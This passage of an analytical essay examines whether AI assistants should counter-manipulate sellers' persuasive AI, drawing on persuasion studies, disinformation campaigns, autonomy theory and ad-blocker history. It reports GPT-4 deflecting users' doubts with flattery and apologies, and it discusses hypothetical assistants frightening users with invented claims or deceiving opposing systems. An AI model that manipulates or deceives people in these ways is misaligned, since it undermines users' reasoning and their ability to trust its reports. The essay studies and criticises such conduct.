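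In one test with real people, 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is close to the 55.9% it achieved with simulated customers, so the gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to humans. The test did not measure whether people rewarded the misleading pitches in particular. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which GPT-4o-mini playing Dorothy cannot easily do. Both trained models are far smaller than current commercial systems. A larger model might follow the instruction to be truthful more reliably, or it might mislead people in ways that a search for new numbers would miss.

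The experiment gives the competition claim some support, but less than the paper's title suggests. No rival adapts in it, because each model's drafts compete against each other during training, and the trained model competes against its untrained version in the test. It also lacks a comparison model trained on randomly chosen drafts, so some of the change may come from the fine-tuning itself. The experiment tests training for approval, which a broker without competitors could also use. Competition would matter mainly by making such training harder for brokers to refuse.

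### Training models to persuade real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, measured how training for persuasion affects accuracy. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, then compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An AI fact-checker with web access then rated 466,769 claims the models had made. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers.

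In the most effective training method, researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open Llama models, this added 2.3 percentage points of opinion change and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It raised the effect of the smallest Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, as much as a 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved. A small brokerage could therefore afford a very persuasive system. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

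Prompts had a larger effect on accuracy. The most persuasive instruction, to rely on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But under that instruction, only 62% of claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published how it retrained the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the company was trying to make it more persuasive.

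This is probably because persuasive conversations contained more factual claims, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a conversation with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would contain about 22 checkable claims, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion fell slightly, though not significantly. This is a weak test of whether lying persuades, because the instruction produced so few extra falsehoods, but the rest of the data support the same conclusion. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate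 claims were no more persuasive.

This weakens the case for escalation, because the contest model assumes that a broker gains influence by manipulating more. If false claims add nothing, a broker that measures its results has no reason to answer a manipulative assistant with more lies. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that instructing a model to manipulate did not reliably make it more influential. The broker's AI may still become less truthful, because the broker rewards whatever closes sales, and closing sales takes many unchecked claims.

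Only one system tried to persuade each participant, so the study supports the competition claim indirectly: competition gives firms a reason to train for persuasion, and such training made models less accurate. A model can also state a wrong figure without exploiting anyone's weaknesses, so inaccuracy is not necessarily manipulation. The participants were paid to discuss politics and may have checked the models' claims less than someone with £10,000 to invest would.

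### Pushing back within a conversation

The most direct support for the resistance claim comes from a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants by Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and Warwick. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, according to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

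When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it. At first it produced more statistics to support its conclusion. If they kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and transparency, but kept the conclusion. When they raised further doubts, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its partnership with the user. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had failed to supply the financial data.

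Not all of this is manipulation. A consultant who asks for a justification should get arguments and figures, and giving them is rational persuasion if they are sound. Apologising and paying compliments while reconsidering nothing is closer to manipulation, because it weakens a doubt without answering it. The consultants also chose when to push back and how hard, and they may have pushed hardest where the answers were already worst. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of resistance from that of a bad answer or a long conversation.

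GPT-4 had no commission to earn. Walsh reports that the researchers blame training that rewards engaging replies, so a system may become pushier under questioning even if nobody planned that response. A broker's AI that also has a sales target could well do the same. Suppose the assistant in the fund case prompts the user to ask about the yearly fee. The broker's AI might reply with another page of past returns and, when she asks again, with an apology and a compliment. The assistant's open defence would then have triggered more manipulation in the same conversation, although nobody had manipulated the broker's side.

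The researchers recommend that people check facts outside the chat. An assistant can do this easily by reading the fund's documents and telling the user the fee. The broker's AI then gets no sign of doubt to respond to.

### French and Russian fake accounts in the Central African Republic

None of these experiments includes a second party that manipulates in reply. The nearest evidence of that comes from covert campaigns run by people. On 15 December 2020, Facebook removed three networks of fake accounts that had targeted African countries. It linked one to individuals associated with the French military, but did not attribute it to the military itself or to the French government. It linked the other two to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman who founded the Wagner mercenary group. Graphika's *More-Troll Kombat*, produced with the Stanford Internet Observatory, reconstructs how the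 French-linked network and one of the Russian-linked networks fought each other in the Central African Republic.

According to Graphika, the French-linked side was the one reacting. Its accounts began in the first half of 2019 by praising French and European contributions to peace, with occasional posts about Wagner and Russian mining. On 30 October 2019, Facebook exposed an earlier set of Prigozhin's networks in Africa. Within three weeks, the French-linked accounts were posting almost entirely about Russian trolls. They published a parody video of a Russian paying for a news article, and one fake account started a group opposing fake news.

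The timing fits poorly with a simple arms race. The French-linked side stepped up its attacks when its rival was weakest, just after Facebook had removed most of the Russian-linked accounts that focused on the country. The Russian-linked side created more than 40 new accounts and pages between January and March 2020, but Graphika judges that it was probably rebuilding what Facebook had taken down rather than retaliating.

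The reaction is clearer in the accounts' posts. Russian-linked accounts began to call French-linked posts fake, and both sides searched for the origins of each other's stolen photographs. Prigozhin's mining company had sponsored a children's cartoon in which a Russian bear rescues an African lion from hyenas. The French-linked side responded with a cartoon about the people who made the first one, including a drunken manager. In May 2020, a fake Russian-linked journalist claimed that a French-linked account had tried to recruit him, and he named three accounts as French agents. Two of them belonged to the network that Facebook later removed. Accounts from the two sides also befriended each other and shared each other's posts, for reasons that remain unclear.

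This supports a limited form of the counter-manipulation claim. Covert attacks on the Russian-linked network led it to put some of its effort into covert counterattacks, and the two sides' methods grew more alike. There is no good evidence that the French-linked campaign made the Russian-linked one larger. The imitation was also incomplete, since the French-linked accounts never posted about the country's coming election, a main subject for the Russian-linked network.

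The campaigns seem to have had little effect on their audience. The French-linked group against fake news had 34 followers. A Russian-linked page devoted to President Faustin-Archange Touadéra had about 50,000, but such counts are easy to inflate. Posts by both sides in local groups typically got one like or none. According to Daily Sabah, Ben Nimmo, Graphika's head of investigations, said that neither side built a significant audience in the country.

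The contest did harm some real people. Russian-linked accounts repeatedly attacked Corbeau News, a local outlet critical of Russia, and one posed as a former Corbeau journalist confessing to its errors. Both sides also accused genuine users of being trolls, and Graphika warns that such accusations make people suspicious of authentic discussion. Follower counts don't measure how far this happened, but the contest model omits this harm when it is used only to determine who wins.

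### The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines

The US military's covert campaign against Chinese vaccines ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes it as a response to false Chinese claims about the origin of Covid-19. In March 2020, Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American service member brought the virus to Wuhan or that it came from Fort Detrick, a US Army base. According to a US Justice Department complaint, Chinese intelligence operatives spread the Fort Detrick story through fake accounts.

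The American campaign first targeted the Philippines. Reporters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials. Many of the accounts posed as Filipinos. They attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, and used a slogan meaning "China is the virus".

Who moved first depends on where one starts the story. *Weaponized* (Bandeira, Aleksejeva et al., 2021), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced the rumours day by day. On 31 December 2019, users of the Chinese platform Weibo speculated that the United States had engineered the virus. Five days later, an account based in Hong Kong insinuated that China had created it. On 26 January, the *Washington Times* suggested that it might be a Chinese bioweapon, and in the following weeks a US senator and others continued to speculate about a Wuhan laboratory. Chinese state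 newspapers began to promote an American origin in late February, and the foreign ministry's spokesman repeated the claim in March.

Bandeira and colleagues found that China's position hardened particularly after repeated American accusations. AP's *Anatomy of a conspiracy* nonetheless gives China the leading role in spreading the bioweapon story. Each government could therefore see its own conduct as a response to the other's. Each was also speaking largely to its own public, so some of the increase might have happened without any rival. Smith similarly argues that arms budgets can grow for domestic reasons.

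The Pentagon was responding to more than false messaging. China was offering masks and vaccines to countries that the United States had left waiting, and President Rodrigo Duterte had asked Xi Jinping for priority access. A senior officer told Reuters that the United States had done badly at sharing vaccines, so it could only "throw shade on China's". This is closer to the competition claim, because a side with little to offer attacked its rival's product. The attack also had little to do with correcting the story about Fort Detrick.

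At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign, and one later said that the military was "stooping lower than the Chinese". A secret order signed in 2019 allowed commanders to bypass them. The campaign had begun as a response to false claims about the virus's origin. By the summer of 2020, it had spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where fake accounts stoked fears among Muslims that Chinese vaccines, which had not yet been released, contained pork gelatin.

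The case supports one half of the escalation process, in which a party that believes it faces manipulation responds with its own and then expands it. It does not establish the other half, in which the rival escalates in turn. Reuters does not report that China increased its own campaign in response, and a covert operation can provoke a rival only if the rival notices it. The campaign ended under pressure from Facebook, which complained to the military in 2020 and to the new Biden administration in early 2021. By that spring, the National Security Council had ordered a stop to all anti-vaccine messaging, though some posts continued for months.

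Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that the campaign's effect was impossible to measure, but that Sinovac was the only vaccine available in the Philippines at the time. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million. However, many Filipinos were already wary of vaccines after a scare over a dengue vaccine, and many distrusted China because of disputes in the South China Sea.

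Public health experts also feared that doubts about Sinovac would spread to other vaccines, including the American ones that arrived later. They pointed to Pakistan, where the CIA had used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in its search for Osama bin Laden. When this became known, it led to a backlash against an unrelated polio campaign and attacks on health workers. An assistant that frightens its user away from a bad fund runs a similar risk. She may start to distrust honest brokers too, and she may distrust the assistant if she finds out what it did.

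## What the contest does to the user's epistemic autonomy

The contest models represent the user as a prize and measure the manipulation she faces by the effort put into it. They cannot show which of her abilities the manipulation damages, or whether it does less damage when it comes from her own assistant.

### Four parts of epistemic autonomy

A person can rely on other people and keep her epistemic autonomy only if she meets certain conditions. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject quotes the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's version of them: she needs independent reasons to think that someone else's judgement is likely to be correct, and she has to weigh that judgement against contrary evidence.

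Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, focus on choices more than beliefs. They divide autonomy into two conditions, competency and authenticity. Competency means having the mental, emotional and social abilities to think a choice through and act on it. Authenticity means that the person would, on reflection, endorse her values and goals as her own. She must in principle be able to examine every motive, though she need not actually do so.

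Together, these accounts suggest four abilities to check in the fund case. Checking only what the user finally buys is not enough, because even an honest warning can change what people do without making them more aware of the manipulation.

| Part of epistemic autonomy | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| Her beliefs respond to reasons | Tell her that the expensive fund has cut its fee to 0.1% and see whether she likes it more |
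| She can see what influences her | Ask why she chose as she did and compare her answer with the transcript |
| She can revise her beliefs later | Correct a false claim a week afterwards and see how much of its effect remains |
| She can judge whom to trust | Let her verify some answers from several advisers and see whose advice she then follows |

Suppose her assistant has scared her off the expensive fund by hinting that the broker is under criminal investigation. Cutting the fee would now make little difference, because the fee is not why she is avoiding the fund. Her reasoning still works in the sense that staying away would be sensible if the broker really were under investigation. As Susser and colleagues note, a deceived person can make a rational decision from false beliefs.

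The user does worst at recognizing what influences her. Susser and colleagues argue that people can cope with influences they know about because they can allow for them when deciding. Here both the broker and her own assistant influence her covertly, and discovering one influence would not reveal the other. She might notice the broker's false deadline and credit her own good sense for avoiding it, unaware that her assistant had steered her.

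The belief is also hard to revise later. She would naturally look to her assistant to catch a false claim, but the assistant is the source of this one. The broker would deny the investigation, and she would dismiss the denial as self-serving.

When judging whom to trust, the user sees that the assistant's advice turned out well and relies on it more. The result is some evidence that the assistant knows about funds, but no evidence that it is honest. *A relational account of intellectual autonomy* (2019) adds that autonomy requires a person to see herself as an equal member of the community of people who seek knowledge together. A user who learns that her assistant scared her instead of showing her two fees may well conclude that its makers thought she couldn't compare them.

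Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that manipulation need not reduce autonomy. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app that reminds her of her goals and points out where social expectations have shaped them. She responds well to reasons and endorses her new life, in which she has dropped several old friends to train for a triathlon. Yet the app seems to have an overpowering influence on her, and they judge that it manipulates her. The example is not very convincing, because the app does openly what she uses it for, and some people would simply call it good coaching. More convincingly, they conclude that whether a technology reduces autonomy has to be tested and cannot be settled by a definition of manipulation.

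### Whether opposite pushes cancel out

The best case for counter-manipulation starts from the fact that somebody is already manipulating the user. Wilkinson (2016) considers health campaigns that play on men's fear of impotence to counter advertisements that make smoking look sexy. Such campaigns seem wrong because manipulation interferes with independence, the part of autonomy that means being free from others' intentional control. But he also examines one defence, that counter-manipulation can prevent the original manipulation and so leave people unmanipulated. LSE's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* makes the similar point that health agencies do not speak against a background of neutral information, since tobacco companies spent years presenting smoking as manly.

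In the fund case, the argument is that if the assistant pushes the user away from the expensive fund as hard as the broker's AI pushed her towards it, she ends up where her own reasoning would have left her. On this view, an assistant that refuses to push leaves her under the broker's influence, so it is not neutral. *Judging Nudging* (Nys and Engelen, 2016) similarly argues that manipulative nudges, which change how a choice is presented, are justifiable when they preserve people's autonomy.

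Whether the pushes cancel depends on how much they vary. Suppose users rate the expensive fund from 0 to 100. The broker's AI raises the rating by 20 points on average, and the assistant lowers it by 20 on average. People differ in what works on them, so each push has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two vary independently. The average net shift is then zero, but the variances add, so its standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The results below assume that the pushes are normally distributed.

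| | Broker's AI pushes alone | Both systems push |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 20 points | 0 points |
| Standard deviation | 10 points | 14 points |
| Users more than 10 points from their own view | 84% | 48% |
| Users more than 20 points from their own view | 50% | 16% |

The argument is therefore partly right. Most users end up closer to their own view than if the assistant had done nothing. But about one in five ends up further away, and almost half are still more than 10 points away from it for reasons they never weighed. The average of zero across all users is a poor guide to where any one of them ends up.

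The counter-push should be compared with an open defence, such as showing each user the two fees, rather than with doing nothing. If an open defence removes only half of whatever shift the broker's AI produced, the remaining shift averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 5. Users are then about 11 points from their own view, compared with 14 when both systems push, measured by the root mean square, which counts both the average and the spread. On these assumptions, open defence does better than a perfectly balanced counter-push if it removes more than about 37% of each shift.

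An assistant could reduce the spread by matching its push to each user. If the two pushes had a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation would fall to about 4.5 points. To do this, the assistant would have to know how far the broker's AI had moved the user and how far sound reasoning alone would have moved her, and if it knew both, it could tell her instead of pushing back. It would need the second figure because, if the fund's record justified 8 of the 20 points, a counter-push of 20 would also undo those 8.

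Even an exact match restores only her rating. She now believes both that the offer closes tonight and that the broker is under investigation, and she can go on believing both because these falsehoods don't contradict each other. Tomorrow she will discover that the offer is still open, and the broker's claim will affect her less. If its effect falls to 5 points while her fear of the investigation still counts for 20, her rating will be 15 points below her own view, even though nobody is pushing her any more.

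Counter-manipulation is easiest to defend in an emergency. Susser and colleagues accept that it could be right to manipulate someone in immediate danger if nothing else would save their life, though they expect such cases to be rare. Buying a fund is not such an emergency, especially if she can cancel the purchase.

### When the user agrees beforehand

Consent in advance removes part of the objection. Suppose the user tells her assistant that if a seller ever manipulates her, it should do whatever it takes to keep her out of any fund that charges more than 0.5%. If the assistant later frightens her away from such a fund, it is pursuing a goal she chose on reflection. That may be enough for someone who, for example, wants to quit smoking and doesn't much care how.

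But the harm to her reasoning remains. Susser and colleagues imagine a man who has struggled all his life with a bad habit that one day disappears. He would be happy, but he might also be confused and suspicious about why it happened, and they describe him as "opaque to himself". Consent would ease his suspicion, since he would know where to look for the cause, but he still would not know which of his present beliefs were true.

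Klenk and Hancock point out that whenever somebody endorses an action, one can ask how she came to endorse it, then how she came to accept her grounds for endorsing it, and so on. Manipulation can occur at any of these steps, so an assistant that can manipulate its user could manipulate her into giving it permission.

Withdrawing consent is even harder. In June, the user decides that the expensive fund's manager is worth the fee after all. Her assistant has to work out whether the broker manipulated her into changing her mind. If it always assumes so, she can never withdraw her consent. A spending limit or a two-day wait before any purchase would protect her money as she asked, without interfering with her beliefs.

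### Filters that decide which opinions look natural

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, has raised the same problem on a much larger scale. He fears that people will ask AI systems to protect their values from change when nobody can reliably distinguish harmful drift from moral progress. He developed the point in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

Christiano described a future in which automated systems read most messages before he does and tell him what effect they are likely to have. Senders would put down deposits or accept legal liability, so that failed attempts at manipulation would cost them something. Dai asked how such a system would handle an attacker who imitates an ordinary conversation, perhaps for years, to convert Christiano to some ideology. He suggested that the system might predict what an uncompromised Wei Dai would naturally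 say and treat anything unusual as a sign that another AI had compromised him.

Suppose Dai honestly changes his mind in a way the filter did not predict. His own AI might warn him that if he tells Christiano, he will look compromised and may get blocked. He could decide to keep quiet, and so could anyone else with an unexpected thought. Moral and intellectual change would then depend more on what the filters let through than on what people work out for themselves. Early errors in the filters could also become permanent, because people would rely on the existing filter to tell whether a proposal for a better one was sincere or an attack.

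This argument counts against open defence as well as counter-manipulation. The filter in Dai's example need not deceive anyone, and a user can agree to every part of it. If assistants also counter-manipulate, the problem gets worse, because a friend's odd new opinion might come from the friend's own assistant.

Christiano replied that he would rather judge a message by its effects than by whether its author seems compromised. If an attacker can predict that a message will lead him into an error, an equally capable defender can predict it too, and can explain the error. If an attacker thinks of several natural remarks and always sends the one that best promotes a certain conclusion, the defender should notice after a few rounds that the errors keep favoring that conclusion.

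Dai answered that the error may be philosophical, and that neither Christiano nor his AI could detect it unless somebody had first worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to philosophical truth. Christiano conceded a related weakness, which is that the defender cannot always tell a biased selection from an honest discussion in which the reasons happen to favour one side, because it never sees the remarks the attacker rejected. He thought this would matter only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the user and her AI do not.

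He suggested that people could put off most of their deliberation about hard moral questions until after the period of rapid technological change. They could also instruct their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and could base new moral conclusions on carefully chosen data. He was not sure people would do this. They might keep arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them from the influence of those arguments.

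Waiting makes sense for questions such as what humanity should do in the distant future, but it helps much less with decisions people have to make in the meantime, such as how to vote or bring up a child. Somebody would also have to choose the data carefully, and that person would have the power over moral change that Dai wanted to keep away from the filters. Still, the reply shows that permanent error is not inevitable. Dai's argument is about a possible future and rests on no data, so it gives a reason to keep filters correctable but no estimate of how likely they are to go wrong.

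### What a provider could do with the permission

An assistant allowed to manipulate its user for her own good needs some idea of what is good for her, and its provider supplies much of that idea. Suppose the provider earns a referral fee from a third fund, which charges 0.4% a year, and the assistant frightens the user into choosing it over the broker's 1.5% fund. After twenty years she has about £5,600 more than the broker's fund would have left her, but about £1,100 less than the 0.2% fund would have. Someone who checked only whether the assistant had protected her from the broker would count this as a success.

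Advertising gives providers a motive to steer users secretly. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay by a security expert and a data scientist, lists Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the search company Perplexity among the companies that had brought advertising into AI products by early 2026. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. The essay gives the example of a user planning a holiday, who may be unable to tell whether her AI recommended a hotel chain because it was best for her or because the chain paid for each mention. The essay establishes a motive but gives no evidence that any of these companies was secretly steering its users.

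An assistant can come to exploit its users without anyone at the provider planning it. The research group Forethought points out that a company might train its AI on something like its own profits without realising how this would bias what the AI tells people. If the company also allowed the AI to frighten users for their own good, training would tend to favour whichever scares made money, and the company could defend each one by naming some benefit to the user. A flat ban on manipulating users leaves less room for such excuses, because an outsider can check the assistant's claims against the facts without having to decide what was good for the user.

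A provider might reply that influence is unavoidable, since an assistant has to put options in some order and in some words. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this argument about nudges in general. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, answers that reliable framing effects are hard to find, and that for many choices, many equivalent wordings produce about the same result. An assistant can therefore avoid steering its user in many cases, though not all.

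Koralus is more worried about scale. People normally try different things and learn from one another's results. If one system quietly steers millions of people towards what it judges to be good for them, they make the same choices and can no longer correct their mistakes this way. The calculation above assumed that errors vary from user to user, but a provider's bias would push all its users in one direction, and averaging across users would not remove it.

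Some commercial pressure also pushes the other way. The essay on Schneier's site notes that companies selling subscriptions need their customers' trust, which gives them a reason to make commitments that outsiders can verify.

### Following an AI companion

An assistant can influence its user without lying or frightening her, by reacting to the other system in front of her. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. A persuader built on GPT-4.1 spent five turns encouraging each participant to eat more regular or more balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined the chat as a fellow target of persuasion. Yuu raised doubts at first, but gave way at the third turn in two groups and stayed unconvinced in the other. Some participants had five turns of small talk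 with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning before the persuasion began.

| Group (120 people each) | Attitude change compared with having no companion |
|---|---|
| Small talk, then Yuu gives way | 0.27 points higher, not significant |
| Yuu gives way, no small talk | 0.16 points lower, not significant |
| Small talk, then Yuu stays unconvinced | 0.36 points lower, significant |

The scale runs from 1 to 5, and the first two figures follow from the group differences that Sasaki and Inaba report. After small talk, participants whose companion gave way changed their attitudes by 0.63 points more than those whose companion held out. Participants' ratings of their own acceptance also jumped at the third turn, when Yuu gave way. But a companion that gave way did not change attitudes significantly more than having no companion. The clearest effect of adding a companion was that a sceptical one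 reduced attitude change.

This result is encouraging for assistants meant to slow their users down, but the experiment cannot show why the sceptical Yuu had this effect. It remained unconvinced and also voiced objections, so participants may have responded to its reasons, its example or both. Participants also rated their acceptance at each turn only after the conversation had ended, when they knew how it had gone. All the measures were self-reports about eating habits, and no manipulator took part.

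The small talk may make it harder for the user to judge whom to trust. Among participants whose companion gave way, those who had chatted with it beforehand changed their attitudes by 0.43 points more. In these chats, Yuu followed instructions to be friendly and to talk about itself, which is no evidence that it is a reliable source on nutrition. An assistant in the fund case could exploit the same effect by pretending to be tempted by the expensive fund and then turning against it so that the user does too. A broker's AI could also exploit the effect by winning over the assistant first.

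### Trust in the assistant and dependence on it

Counter-manipulation also gives the user less reason to believe her assistant when it tells the truth. Suppose 10% of brokers are under investigation. An honest assistant reports every such case and wrongly reports an investigation for 1% of the other brokers. When it says a broker is under investigation, the chance that this is true is 10/(10 + 0.9), or about 92%. A counter-manipulating assistant also reports every real case, but it falsely reports an investigation for 20% of the other brokers to scare clients away. The chance that its report is true is 10/(10 + 18), or about 36%.

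This policy works only while the user doesn't know about it and therefore trusts the assistant far too much. Once she knows, she should mostly disbelieve the story, including when she most needs to hear it. Users can also become suspicious without proof. According to the essay on Schneier's site, many users were already speculating in early 2026 that ChatGPT's answers contained paid placements.

Dependence is a risk even if the assistant never deceives anyone. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) cite studies from 2024 and 2025 to warn that people who hand their thinking to AI systems may lose some of their ability to reason critically. An assistant that solves problems before its user notices them could also weaken her curiosity. These are mostly forecasts, and the paper reports no experiment testing them.

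The same paper, by Marchal and colleagues at Google, makes a strong case for having an assistant. It describes AI agents as a possible "epistemic backstop" against manipulation. In a meeting with a financial broker, an agent could explain the jargon, check the advice for conflicts of interest and suggest questions to ask. Koralus adds that people who refuse such help may become unable to pursue their goals effectively as their choices grow more complicated. He wants AI systems to help as Socrates did, by asking good questions, and to leave the judgement to the user.

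Whether this kind of help protects the user's reasoning or replaces it depends largely on whether she can reuse it without the assistant. Marchal and colleagues want agents to show what their conclusions rest on and to state when those conclusions would no longer hold. In the fund case, the assistant could say that it would recommend the expensive fund if there were good reason to expect its manager to beat the cheaper fund by more than 1.3 percentage points a year before fees. The user can apply that test to the next fund without help. If the assistant instead tells her a story about a criminal investigation, she will need it just as much next time. Researchers could measure the difference by having people choose several funds with one kind of assistant or the other, then removing the assistant and recording who still asks about the fee.

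Forethought argues that such differences could compound, because people with good information and tools find it easier to recognise what improves their reasoning, and so to get better tools. A user whose assistant manipulates her, by contrast, has poor means of finding out that she should replace it. Both effects have limits, since deceived people often become suspicious and the facts eventually become hard to ignore, but Forethought expects AI to change faster than people and institutions can adapt.

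## Deceiving the opposing system instead of the user

An assistant that manipulates its user damages the reasoning it is supposed to protect. It could avoid this by deceiving the broker's AI, one of the three possible targets of counter-manipulation. In the fund case, it might claim that the user already has an offer from a cheaper rival, or pose as twenty other clients who keep asking about fees. The user still knows what both funds cost, and nobody has frightened her. The assistant can also tell her what it is doing, which would ruin most tricks aimed at her.

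In the contest model, this approach has a real chance of reducing manipulation, because decoys can raise the manipulator's cost per unit of manipulation by making it waste effort on clients who don't exist. Suppose winning is again worth 100 and the assistant puts 25 units into open defence. If decoys double the manipulator's cost from 1 to 2, its best reply falls from 25 units to about 10, and the assistant doesn't manipulate its own user.

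But the manipulator's average profit has also fallen, from 25 to about 9, so it would pay up to 16 for a filter that recognises decoys. A perfect filter would bring manipulation back up to 25 and give the assistant a reason to build better decoys. On this account, the two sides compete over detection, and how much manipulation the user faces depends on which side is ahead.

### Ad blockers and the sites that evade them

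An ordinary ad blocker stops advertisements from loading or appearing without deceiving anyone, but publishers have still fought it. *How do we end the advertising arms race?* lists three of their responses: paying to get advertisements past the blocker, running software that puts them back on the page, and turning away visitors who use a blocker.

Some of these responses left users worse off than the advertisements had. The Register's *Revealed* (2017) describes code from Instart Logic that bypassed ad blockers. Raymond Hill, who develops the blocker uBlock Origin, called the technique extremely hostile to users because it let outside companies read and write cookies even when users had chosen to block them. A developer of the Brave browser reported that the code also detected tools for inspecting network traffic. A purely defensive tool can therefore provoke escalation even if it deceives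 no one.

Part of this contest ended in a deal. Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, runs a programme that lets "acceptable" advertisements through, and large advertising networks pay to take part. CITP Blog's *AdNauseam, Google, and the Myth of the “Acceptable Ad”*, a post by the makers of a rival tool, objects that the programme addresses only annoying advertisements, not tracking. Brokers could similarly pay an assistant's provider to have it judge their funds less strictly, which would end the conflict but leave the user unprotected.

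Law can also give the defender a lasting advantage. Where advertisers must make their advertisements recognisable to people, a blocker can search the visible page for the same signs a reader would see, and advertisers can't legally hide them. Similarly, the assistant can always look up the fund's published 1.5% fee, even if the broker's AI changes its pitch every week.

### AdNauseam's decoy clicks

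AdNauseam, a browser extension released in 2014, hides advertisements and simulates clicks on them in the background. A company that tracks clicks to work out what someone likes then learns very little, because the software may have clicked on everything. In *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, its designers Howe and Nissenbaum expected the fake clicks to cost advertisers money, since advertisers generally pay for each click, and to make them distrust the advertising networks. With enough users, they thought, this might force advertisers to filter out the fake clicks, track people less, or both.

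One such filter, which already worked against AdNauseam, answers a click on an ad with a small program and counts the click only if the program runs. AdNauseam doesn't run these programs because they might be malware. To beat the filter, it would have to run them on the user's computer, and Howe and Nissenbaum had not found a way to do this that was safe enough for users on every system. Competition with an opposing system can therefore push a tool that defends the user to risk her safety, even when the competition doesn't affect her beliefs.

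The decoys did not protect the individual user better than blocking alone. In tests on popular websites, AdNauseam contacted fewer outside companies than an unprotected browser or Adblock Plus did, but more than uBlock Origin, because it has to load advertisements in order to click on them. The decoys were meant to provide a collective benefit. If enough false clicks enter the data, tracking becomes less valuable, which also helps people who don't use the extension.

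*The ad blocker that fights back* (2025) recounts a 2021 test by MIT Technology Review with Nissenbaum, in which Google's systems accepted many of AdNauseam's clicks and billed advertisers for them. Input likewise reports that Google failed to filter out most of them. But an accepted click doesn't show that the user's profile became less accurate, or that anyone tracked people less. According to its sales page, ClickCease offers advertisers a service that flags devices with unusual clicking and blacklists them for all its customers. The page cites AdNauseam as a reason to buy, but it is poor evidence that the service works.

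Google went further in January 2017, removing AdNauseam from the Chrome Web Store and disabling installed copies. The developers had distributed about 50,000 copies in the preceding six months, mostly through that store. According to Consumerist's *Why Is Google Blocking This Ad-Blocker On Chrome?* (2017), browser makers had generally stayed out of disputes between ad blockers and websites. Google said it removed the extension because an extension should have a single clear purpose, and later added that one extension should not both block and hide advertisements. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that most blockers do both. Motherboard noted that AdBlock, Adblock Plus and uBlock Origin all stayed in the store.

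Deception may not have been why Google removed AdNauseam from its store. Google did not always tolerate plain ad blockers either, and had removed several from its Android store in 2013. AdNauseam had also just begun to spare websites that promised not to track their visitors, and its developers speculated that Google feared this would draw advertisers away from tracking. Whatever the reason, Google owned both a system that AdNauseam deceived and the store where most users got it, so it could remove the extension instead of building a better filter. In August 2026, Howe's *AdNauseam* page in Mozilla's store still offered the extension to Firefox users. An assistant that deceives sellers would face the same risk of removal if it ran on a platform that earns money from those sellers.

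### The ethical defence of obfuscation

Obfuscation means adding misleading or ambiguous data so that an observer cannot pick out the true data. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum ask anyone who builds such a system whether its aims are laudable and whether some alternative could achieve them with fewer drawbacks. Howe and Nissenbaum answer the first question for AdNauseam by arguing that constant, secretive surveillance against most users' wishes violates the principles of liberal democracy, so disrupting it is morally defensible.

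Their answer to the second question is weaker. They say they cannot settle the comparison of costs, that their critics also lack evidence, and that regulation has made little progress. But their own tests found that an ordinary blocker exposes the individual user to fewer outside companies. The case for the decoys must therefore rest on protest and on the collective benefit, and they left measuring that benefit to future work.

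They also reject the charge of click fraud, because fraudsters click to make money and AdNauseam's users make none. The motives differ, but the advertiser pays in both cases. ClickGUARD, another company that sells protection against false clicks, gives the example of a tennis fan who regularly visits pages where a small tennis shop advertises. The fan's extension could keep using up the shop's budget, even though the shop may have had no say in how the advertising network tracks people.

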